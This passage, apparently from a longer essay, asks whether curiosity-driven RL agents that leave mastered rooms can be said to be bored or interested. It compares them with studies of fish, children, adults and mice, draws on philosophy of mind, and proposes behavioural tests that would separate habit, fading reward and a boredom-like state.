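"Helplessness" fits somewhat better, because the fish can't affect what it sees. But psychologists usually use "learned helplessness" only for an animal that has learned that its actions are useless and then fails to act even when acting would work. The fish keeps going back to trying, which suggests it has not reached this state. Giving up for a while may just save energy.

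Three changes to the experiment would help to distinguish these explanations:

- **Let swimming work again.** A helpless fish should be slow to take advantage of this. One that was saving energy should resume normal swimming soon after its next attempt succeeds.
- **Show something new while the fish is resting.** A bored fish should respond more strongly than one that has been swimming successfully, as the mink from bare cages did.
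- **Let swimming work throughout, but keep the scene unchanged for hours.** Boredom could make a fish stop here too, while futility could not.

On present evidence, it is safest to attribute neither interest nor boredom to the fish, and the agent's formula gives even less support for boredom. If swimming always worked, the agent's two world models would eventually make the same predictions, and the mismatch reward would fall to nearly zero. Only the penalty for effort would remain, so the agent should stop swimming. A real fish swims in this situation to hold its place, a goal the agent did not have after its head was fixed. The agent and the fish could therefore behave in opposite ways when swimming works, even though they behave alike when it is futile.

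### Children in a maze

In *Exploring Exploration*, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020) proposed comparing children with agents in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D game worlds for training agents. Four- and five-year-olds used a controller with the same four actions an agent would have. They first explored a maze freely, then searched for a piece of candy in a maze with the same layout.

The children varied greatly. The researchers divided them into three groups according to how much of the maze they explored without a goal.

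| Group | Share of maze explored freely | Average steps to the candy afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Low explorers | 22% | 95 |
| Medium explorers | 44% | 89 |
| High explorers | 71% | 66 |

Kosoy and colleagues suggest that the children built a mental map while exploring and used it later, which would fit the idea that curiosity is useful even when it has no immediate goal. But a child who is good with the controller would also cover more ground and reach the candy sooner. When the researchers blocked the direct route to the candy, they found no relationship between how much children had explored and how many steps they took. They describe all these results as preliminary.

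The children also explored systematically. Kosoy and colleagues compared the children's choices at junctions and dead ends with depth-first search, a procedure that follows a path to its end and goes back to the most recent unexplored turning. The children's choices matched it 90% of the time when they explored freely and 96% when they were looking for the candy.

The researchers expected that most learning agents would not search this way, because such agents usually have to come across something interesting before a curiosity reward can draw them back to it. To search this way, an agent would also need some memory of where it had been. However, the researchers reported no results from trained agents. The "agent" in the comparison was the fixed search procedure, so the experiment shows how children explore, but not how much a curious agent resembles them.

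### People and agents in an open world

Lidayan and colleagues tested 24 adults and 26 children aged eight and over in Crafter, the same game in which they trained the agents described above. The players learned what the buttons did but received no goal and saw no score. They could play for up to 20 minutes.

The adults explored better than both kinds of reward-free agents on every measure. The agents needed more than 100 times as much interaction with the game to reach similar performance. People took about five steps per second, so a full session lasted roughly 6,000 steps. Each agent trained for a million steps, which would take a person more than 55 hours at that pace.

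Part of the difference comes from what the players already knew. About 92% of the children and 79% of the adults had played video games, and most had played Minecraft, which Crafter resembles. They could guess that a tree provides wood and that a skeleton is dangerous. The agents started without this knowledge, although the researchers gave them labels for nearby objects so they didn't have to learn to recognize the objects from images. People may explore better because they know what to try, so the comparison doesn't show that they have a better curiosity reward.

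Lidayan and colleagues looked for the motives behind exploration by calculating three quantities from each player's record: entropy (the variety of states visited), information gain, and empowerment (control over the environment). In people, higher entropy and empowerment were associated with more achievements, but higher information gain was not. In both people and agents, entropy rose quickly and then leveled off, while empowerment rose steadily. The researchers suggest that entropy might be a useful reward at first, and empowerment later.

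These correlations are weak evidence of what people want. Each state's description included what the player was carrying, so someone who made a new tool automatically reached new states. Skilled players would therefore score higher on entropy even if they cared only about making tools. Agents also don't necessarily end up with the most of what they seek. The agent rewarded for entropy reached less entropy than the other trained agents.

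An earlier version of the study, *What Can AI Learn from Human Exploration?* (2023), reported that quantities such as information gain consistently correlated with successful exploration in both people and agents. In the later version, information gain no longer correlated with it in people. Lidayan and colleagues point out that a player can gain a lot of information by trying many actions that accomplish nothing, and that the results depend on how researchers define a state.

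Combining two rewards can produce more humanlike behavior, at least in simulations. When Mantiuk and colleagues added empowerment to information gain, their agent explored most of its grid but avoided the slippery ice after learning that it couldn't control its movements there. They did not test people in the same grid.

Some of the children who played Crafter talked to themselves during the game. Among the ten who spoke enough to analyze, those who mentioned goals more often, such as "I need meat!", also had more achievements per episode. The sample is very small, and skilled players may just have more goals to talk about. Still, these children were choosing their own goals, which neither reward-free agent was designed to do. One player said, "maybe i should just figure out what happens when i die." A curious agent has to learn from experience what happens after it dies, whereas this player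 was thinking about it before trying it.

### Mice and a new ball

*Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) describes a test closer to the mink experiments. Mice explored a white box about 30 centimeters across. The box held a small rubber ball from the start for some mice, while for others the experimenters added the ball after the mouse had spent ten minutes in the empty box. They did the same with an agent in a simulated box.

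The mice touched the ball sooner when it appeared in a box they already knew than in an unfamiliar one. The agent, called Dreamer, took longer in the familiar box, possibly because most of its stored experience came from the empty box, so it was slow to learn about the ball. Training the agent more on the more interesting parts of its past experience made the two times roughly equal. Unlike the mice, it still did not touch the ball sooner in the familiar box.

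This suggests that a difference in behavior need not come from a difference in reward. An agent can receive a high reward for something new and still be slow to approach it because it learns slowly.

### What each comparison controls

No study controls everything that could make a living subject and an agent behave differently. The table compares the four main ones.

| Study | Task | Body and senses | Prior knowledge | Time scale | Fitting to the subjects |
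|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modirshanechi and colleagues | Same for people and models | People see images, models receive abstract states | Both know of three goals, but people also bring everyday experience | Five episodes for both | 27 parameters in the novelty model |
| Keller and colleagues | Closely similar | Simulated body with five joints | Agent first learns free swimming | Millions of training steps for the agent | Reward designed around the fish's behavior |
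| Kosoy and colleagues | Same maze | Same four actions | Children know about rooms and corridors | No trained agents | None |
| Lidayan and colleagues | Same game | Same actions, but agents receive labels instead of images | Most people had played similar games | 20 minutes for people, a million steps for agents | None |

The two studies that tested people and models or agents on the same task have different strengths. Modirshanechi and colleagues first fitted their models to human data, then ran them for the same number of episodes as the players. Lidayan and colleagues did not adjust their agents to resemble people, so any similarity is more informative, but the agents needed far more experience than the people did. An ideal study would first train an agent on curiosity in other games, then give it and a person the same 20 minutes in a game that is new to both.

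### Matching the average but not the individual

An agent can match a group of animals on average and still lack behavior seen in some of them. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) compared mice with agents in a hexagonal arena, although the agents had a task to complete and so were not trained only on curiosity. Mice took an average of 14.04 steps to finish, a standard agent took 7.09, and a modified agent took 13.89. The places the modified agent visited overlapped 86.1% with those the mice visited, compared with 20.9% for the standard agent. But some mice stayed very close to the walls for an entire trial, and the modified agent did not.

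The novelty model of human choices has a similar weakness. It matched 43 group statistics more closely than competing models did, but it mispredicted well over a third of individual choices in the first episode. All players in a group shared the same fitted parameters, so the model could account for differences in which images they had seen, but not in how much they cared about novelty. In the monster game, where the researchers estimated separate weights for each person, those weights varied widely.

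Averages can also hide disengagement. In Crafter, far more children than adults stopped playing early, including some who were still unlocking achievements very quickly. A learning-progress formula predicts that people leave when their progress slows, so it does not easily explain why those fast-progressing children left. They may have been bored, tired of the controller or eager to see the rest of the museum where most of the testing took place. The agents could not quit early, because the researchers decided when their training ended.

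## What similar behavior can and cannot establish

The records of play in Crafter do not show why some children stopped early, and an agent that walks out of a familiar room presents the same difficulty. How much this matters depends on what an observer wants to claim. There are at least five possibilities:

- **Useful description.** "Interested" and "bored" are handy words for what the agent does.
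- **Prediction.** Someone who thinks of the agent in these words can forecast behavior that nobody has seen yet.
- **Shared computation.** The agent and an animal calculate the same quantity, such as learning progress, and act on it.
- **State.** The agent is in a state of interest or boredom, which plays the same part in the agent as it does in an animal.
- **Feeling.** There is something it is like for the agent to be in that state.

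Each claim is generally stronger than the one before, though the order isn't strict, since an agent might have a state that works like boredom but rests on a calculation no animal makes. The table shows what each claim would need and what the four behavioral signatures contribute to it.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What the signatures supply |
|---|---|---|
| Useful description | Observers agree on when the words apply, and the words don't mislead | Leaving mastered places fits "bored." Lingering at screens and handling objects fit "interested." |
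| Prediction | Forecasts, written down in advance, that beat chance and simpler descriptions | Some support, mainly from survival |
| Shared computation | The same change to a task shifts the behavior of agent and animal in the same way | Time spent at noisy screens and the timing of departures, because the formulas differ there |
| State | Something inside the agent that monotony causes, that lasts, and that changes its response to many things | Very little |
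| Feeling | A sign that would be less likely if the agent felt nothing | None |

Survival provides some of the best support for the prediction claim. Someone who thinks of an agent as bored by what it knows well can predict that it will avoid being sent back to the start of a game, and Burda and colleagues' agents did. The support is limited because agents rewarded for avoiding surprise can also learn to stay alive.

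### Reasons to take the behavior seriously

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do: from its physics, from its design, or from what it would be rational to do given the beliefs and desires we suppose it has. He called the third the intentional stance, and one of his examples was a chess computer. Its opponent can't trace the circuits and seldom knows the program, but can predict many of the computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett held that if this strategy predicts a system's behavior reliably and in great detail, the system has beliefs and desires, and there is nothing more to having them.

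A curious agent does fairly well by this standard. If it wants to see things it can't yet predict, it should leave rooms it has mastered, put off dying and stay in front of a television, and agents that seek prediction error have done all three. But these predictions come from assuming that the agent desires the unpredictable. Assuming that it feels interest and boredom predicts its behavior less well, since most people would eventually get bored with static.

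*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition, that attributing a desire must show what a range of behaviors have in common when a description of the underlying mechanisms would miss it. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers all of this behavior and nothing else. "It wants food" does identify what the behavior has in common. A thermostat would fail the condition because one simple mechanism covers everything it does.

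Curious agents fall somewhere in between. A network that has learned to play Breakout may have little in common with one that has learned to play Mario, except that both behave in ways that lead to prediction error. They share an aim, as the different behaviors in the animal's search for food do. But a one-line formula already expresses that aim, and calling it "interest" adds only associations from human life.

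Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. On this view, boredom might be whatever state arises when nothing engages a system and then drives it to look for something else. A program with the right causal organization would be bored in the same sense as a person, whatever its hardware. Similar behavior would be evidence of similar internal organization, but the two are not the same. In *Consciousness without biology*, the philosopher Dung argues that the laws of nature allow some silicon systems to be conscious. If he is right, an agent's hardware doesn't rule out feelings, but that doesn't show that any curious agent has them.

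### Animal tests for machines

Researchers have proposed many behavioral tests of whether an animal is conscious. Dung (2022), in *Assessing tests of animal consciousness*, sets out eight standards for judging these tests and holds that a test provides stronger evidence the more of them it meets. He has also argued that the best tests can be used on machines, provided nobody built the machine to pass them. He compares a machine built to pass the tests to a scientific hypothesis invented to fit one awkward result, which should not impress anyone by fitting that result.

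One of the tests comes from the philosopher Jonathan Birch. It starts from several abilities that consciousness seems to help with in people, such as:

- connecting two stimuli separated by a short gap;
- connecting a sight with a sound;
- quickly relearning a rule that has been reversed.

The experimenter shows an animal a stimulus and follows it almost at once with a second one, the mask, which prevents people from consciously seeing the first. If the animal loses the whole group of abilities with the mask and regains them all without it, consciousness is a good explanation for why they occur together.

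The other test uses a cue that always appears on the opposite side of a screen from a target. When the cue lasts 250 milliseconds, people and rhesus monkeys learn to use it and find the target faster than they do with cues that predict nothing. When it lasts only 17 or 33 milliseconds, they are slower than with such cues. The shorter cue slows them down instead of just helping less, which suggests two different kinds of processing. People report seeing only the longer cue.

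These tests are much more demanding than watching an agent leave a room. Neither test includes any of the four signatures, and no published study seems to have given the tests to a reward-free agent. Many of the agents would struggle to take them. A policy that receives only the last four frames of a game can't connect two stimuli that are further apart than that, unless something on the screen still shows that the first one occurred. Passing would not establish boredom, because the tests concern conscious perception. Dung acknowledges that experiences that feel good or bad would need separate tests.

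### The same behavior from different causes

In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the brain scientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined simple machines with sensors at the front and motors at the back. In one of them, described in teaching notes from the University of Sussex, each sensor is connected to the motor on the opposite side and slows that motor when it detects more of something, such as light. The vehicle slows near a lamp, turns away from it, and may drift off to another. It has no memory and learns nothing, yet Braitenberg calls it an "EXPLORER" that "keeps an eye open for other, perhaps stronger sources."

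Braitenberg's vehicle may look as if it has lost interest when it leaves a lamp, although it responds to a lamp in the same way on the hundredth visit as on the first. A curious agent's behavior changes as it learns. The example is therefore a strong objection to calling an agent bored because it left something once, but a much weaker objection to using the robot dog's activity curves as evidence, which rose and fell while the toys stayed in place.

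Braitenberg also concluded that it is easier to design a mechanism that does something than to work out how nature does it, as Shalizi explains in *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*. Braitenberg thought that people who see only the behavior tend to overestimate how complicated the mechanism is.

Morgan's canon, a rule from 1894, seems to guard against this mistake. The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote, as quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, that nobody should attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it. The canon appears to rule out attributing boredom to curious agents, since a falling reward is enough to explain why they leave.

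However, the canon may not suit this case. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, suggests that it may be the most misrepresented statement in the history of comparative psychology, and Steward (2018), in *Morgan's Canon*, argues that people have extended it to contexts where it does not belong. The canon is most useful when nobody knows what is going on inside an animal, but the designers of a curious agent wrote its reward formula. They still don't know whether a falling reward is a simpler explanation than boredom or is what boredom consists of in such an agent. A functionalist could accept the canon and still choose the second answer.

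*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) presents an influential argument that behavior alone does not establish intelligence. Block imagines a machine that can hold an hour's conversation on any subject. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin that way, picks one at random and types the next line. It answers as well as a person would, but according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster," because its programmers did all the thinking.

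A machine could imitate boredom by storing what a curious agent does in every possible situation and looking up each action. It would leave each room at the same moment as the agent, without predicting or learning anything. If boredom depends on what causes the departure, then leaving at the right moment is not enough for boredom.

But Block's machine is very different from an actual curious agent. In reply to the objection that every machine merely displays its programmers' intelligence, Block says that a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own. The designers of a curious agent did not list the rooms it should leave, or even know which rooms it would find, so by Block's standard the agent's exploration is its own.

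*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the linguistic behavior of Block's machine, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. Whether or not this reply works for conversation, observing more behavior would often expose the imitation of boredom in practice, because a recording made in one set of rooms contains no response to a room that nobody anticipated.

Similar behavior is weaker evidence of boredom in an agent than in an animal. When the mink from bare cages spent more time with new objects, it was reasonable to suspect boredom partly because mink and people are both mammals, with related brains and a common ancestor. If boredom produces such behavior in people, something similar may well produce it in mink. An agent has no such relation to people, however similarly it behaves, so one of the main reasons for inferring boredom in animals doesn't apply to agents,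 though this doesn't show that they lack boredom.

### Did the designers build in the signs?

Some machines show signs of feeling because they learned them from people. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem, though it doesn't require anyone to intend deception, in an essay in YFile (2023), the news site of York University in Canada. Their main example is LaMDA, a Google language model that told an engineer it was afraid of being switched off. This statement is not evidence of fear, as it would be from a person, because LaMDA was designed to produce what a person might say and its training data were full of people describing their feelings.

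The same problem applies to facial expressions. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that looks pained when a trainee doctor presses too hard. Andrews and Birch point out that the robot only has to register pressure and produce the matching expression. Its designers copied the outward sign of pain without whatever normally causes it. Animals don't raise this worry. Birch says in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think* that someone studying a mouse doesn't have to wonder whether it knows what people find persuasive.

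In this respect a reward-free agent is closer to the mouse. It learns from its own play, without recordings of human players or descriptions of boredom. People designed its games, some of them to hold attention, but the design affects where the agent goes more than how it stops going there.

The designers also chose the reward, which could revive the worry. Schmidhuber put "curiosity and boredom" in the title of his 1991 paper and expected his controller to move on from what it had mastered. When an agent does this, we may seem to learn more about his intentions than about the agent.

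An agent's behavior can still count as evidence when a designer has shaped its rewards. Natural selection also shaped the rewards of animals, through the behavior those rewards produced. If shaping were enough to cancel the evidence, a rat that tired of its favorite food would not count as evidence either. What the designer was selecting for matters more. Schmidhuber wanted a better world model, and an agent can get one by leaving a place it has already learned, as a rat may, whereas the makers of the robotic patient wanted the pained expression itself.

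The worry therefore returns to the extent that someone selected the sign directly:

- It is strong for the virtual zebrafish, because Keller and colleagues designed its reward with the fish's behavior in mind.
- It is moderate for the playroom agent, because Haber and colleagues tuned the error threshold "for object attention."
- It is weak for the agents that danced with skulls or exploited the moving banks in Bank Heist, since nobody seems to have planned either behavior.

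Unfortunately, the unplanned behaviors are also the least like anything on a list of signs of boredom.

A team can also select for a sign in a less obvious way, without building it in. For example, it could try ten rewards and publish only the one whose agent looked most curious. Reporting all ten would largely solve this.

Dung treats it as a warning sign if the only reason to consider a machine a candidate for consciousness is that it passes the test. It is hard to think of any other reason to suspect that a small network playing Breakout is conscious. Andrews and Birch would look for such reasons in a system's architecture. They would compare species in which sentience evolved separately, perhaps including octopuses, insects and mammals, to find what they have in common. They do not think current theories are yet good enough to identify which features to look for.

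### An agent leaves a mastered room

Suppose a reward-free agent spends most of its early episodes in a room with three levers. A million steps later, it can predict what each lever does, and it walks straight to the door.

"It got bored with the levers" is a fair summary if the reader knows that the change took many episodes and doesn't imagine the agent tiring of the levers during a single visit, or disliking them. The summary also includes an explanation. Block observes, in another essay, that everyday descriptions of behavior often assume a mental cause. The same motions could be throwing or a dance to shake off ants, depending on their cause. Saying that the agent "leaves out of boredom" rather than "walks to the door" likewise adds a cause to the description of its motion.

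To test the prediction claim, an observer could write down what a bored agent should do after each of three changes to the room. If a new lever appears, the agent should stop to try it. If the door is locked, the agent should pace and look for another way out. If one lever starts switching on lights at random, the agent should play with it for a while and then give up.

The formula for prediction error gives the same prediction as the word "bored" for the new lever, as long as the agent keeps learning, but different predictions for the locked door and the random lights. Under the formula, an agent behind a locked door with nothing left to learn has no reason to search, and an agent watching the random lights never has a reason to stop. "Bored" is therefore useful to someone who knows nothing about the agent, but anyone who knows the formula will make better predictions with it.

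When the agent leaves a lever helps show whether it shares a computation with people. If its prediction error falls quickly and then stays at 0.3, a learning-progress agent leaves soon afterward, while a prediction-error agent stays unless it can get a higher error elsewhere. The learning-progress agent behaves more like the players in Poli and colleagues' game, who tended to stay while they were making progress. But those players chose where to go next mainly by novelty, so the agent could share at most part of their computation.

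The state claim has less support. A bored person leaves because of a condition they are in at the time. Many game-playing agents have no such condition, because their policy responds to the last few frames and not to the reward. Such an agent would still leave the room if someone switched off the reward calculation as it entered.

A functionalist could reply that the boredom belongs to the whole learning system, including the world model, the reward and the training procedure. In that system, a low reward leads to a change of activity, though over days of play instead of minutes. This position is coherent, but it covers only a small part of the role boredom plays in people. A bored person wants to be engaged and can't be. The agent that walks out has found something else to do, so the agent behind the locked door is a better place to look for boredom.

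The feeling claim depends on how likely the departure would be if the agent felt nothing. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds of feeling after = odds before × P(leaves, if it feels) / P(leaves, if it doesn't)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rat that can feel boredom leaves a monotonous place 90% of the time, and a rat that can't feel boredom leaves 30% of the time for other reasons. The ratio is 3, so seeing a rat leave turns even odds that it can feel boredom into odds of three to one. For the agent, the formula and the training make leaving almost certain whether or not it can feel boredom. If both probabilities are 95%, the ratio is 1, and seeing the agent leave doesn't change the odds.

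Even before we consider behavior, the ancestry and physiology that mink share with humans make it more likely that mink feel interest or boredom than that agents do. A skeptic about agents can therefore consistently take signs of these feelings seriously in mink, even when the behavior is the same.

A functionalist may object that an agent with the right organization must feel something, so the same agent without feeling is impossible. That may be right, but then the argument for feeling rests on functionalism and the agent's program, which can be read before the agent acts, so watching it leave the room adds no evidence. There is also no agreed theory of consciousness to settle the question. According to Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025), the field has to develop a range of tests without assuming that any one theory is correct.

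### Tests with different outcomes

Behavior could still help decide between weaker explanations of why an agent leaves. Three of them make different predictions:

- **Learned habit.** Past training made leaving likely in rooms that look like this one. What the agent could learn there now makes no difference.
- **Fading reward.** The agent goes where its curiosity reward is highest, and the reward in this room has fallen.
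- **Boredom-like state.** Monotony builds up something inside the agent that makes it seek almost any change, and stimulation reduces it.

Experimenters can copy an agent exactly, which they can't do with a mink. They could give copies of one trained agent different experiences and then the same test, so that pre-existing differences between individuals would not affect the result. All the copies should keep learning, because a frozen policy could not respond to a change in reward.

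**Deprivation.** One copy of the agent spends a short time in an empty room, another spends much longer there, and a third spends the longer time in a furnished room. Each then enters a new room with three unfamiliar objects: one that is easy to learn, one that is hard to learn, and one of a kind the agent used to ignore. If the agent has a boredom-like state, the copy that spent longer in the empty room should show more interest in all three, even the kind it used to ignore. The difference should disappear after a little stimulation, as it did when the mink moved to better cages. If fading reward explains the behavior, each copy should approach whatever promises the most reward, and time in the empty room should make little difference once the experimenter has fixed the scale of the reward. If the behavior is a habit, deprivation should not affect what the agent approaches.

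In the comparison of mice with the Dreamer agent, only the mice touched a new ball sooner when they knew the box well. This counts against a boredom-like state in this agent, though the agent may just have learned too slowly.

**Waiting to escape.** A delay can test what an agent will accept to leave a room, without the outside penalty that an electric shock would require. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.1 per step in its current room and could get 0.5 per step in the next, but the door opens only after a wait without reward. If fading reward explains its behavior, then with γ = 0.99 an agent that knows both rooms should wait up to 160 steps, but it shouldn't wait at all if the next room also gives 0.1. If it has a boredom-like state, it should sometimes wait even then, for a change, and accept longer waits the longer it has been shut in. If it is acting from habit, its willingness to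 wait should depend on how the door looks and not on what lies behind it.

**Return after forgetting.** Once the agent has stopped visiting a mastered room, the experimenter replaces its world model with an older copy that hasn't been trained on the room, and leaves the policy unchanged. If the agent stopped visiting because the reward fell, the reward will be high again whenever it happens to visit, and further training should bring it back. For a second group, time passes but the world model retains what it learned about the room. A boredom-like state should fade during the break, so these agents should also return for a while, even though they have nothing new to learn there. If the agents stayed away out of habit, neither group should return, at least until training replaces the habit.

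**New worlds.** The last test puts the agent in a world with unfamiliar pictures, where some rooms take twice as long to learn as others. If the agent leaves rooms because the reward fades, it should stay longer in the harder ones, provided it can make some progress there. If it leaves out of habit, its departures should depend on chance resemblances to old rooms. Only a boredom-like state should carry over from one room to the next, making the agent give up sooner on a second dull room even if it has nothing in common with the first.

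| Test | Learned habit | Fading reward | Boredom-like state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprivation | No effect on what the agent approaches | Approaches whatever promises the most reward | More interest in almost everything, soon satisfied |
| Paying to escape | Depends on how the door looks | Waits only for a room that pays more | Sometimes waits for a room that pays the same |
| Return after forgetting | No return | Returns if the world model has forgotten the room | Also returns after a break without forgetting |
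| New worlds | Depends on resemblance to old rooms | Stays longer where there is more to learn | One dull room shortens the stay in the next |

Agents trained on the standard curiosity formulas would probably match the middle column, because nothing in those formulas builds up during monotony. Behavior that matched the last column would be the first good behavioral evidence for the state claim.

The behavior would also be easy to fake. A programmer could add a counter that rises while nothing new happens, resets when something does, and makes the agent try anything within reach once it gets high enough. This agent would probably pass the deprivation test on the first attempt, which would be no more surprising than the robotic patient's grimace. The result would mean much more if the agent's designers had not known about the tests and the experimenters had published their predictions beforehand.

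The table has no column for felt boredom because felt boredom and an unfelt state that works the same way would produce the same result in every row.
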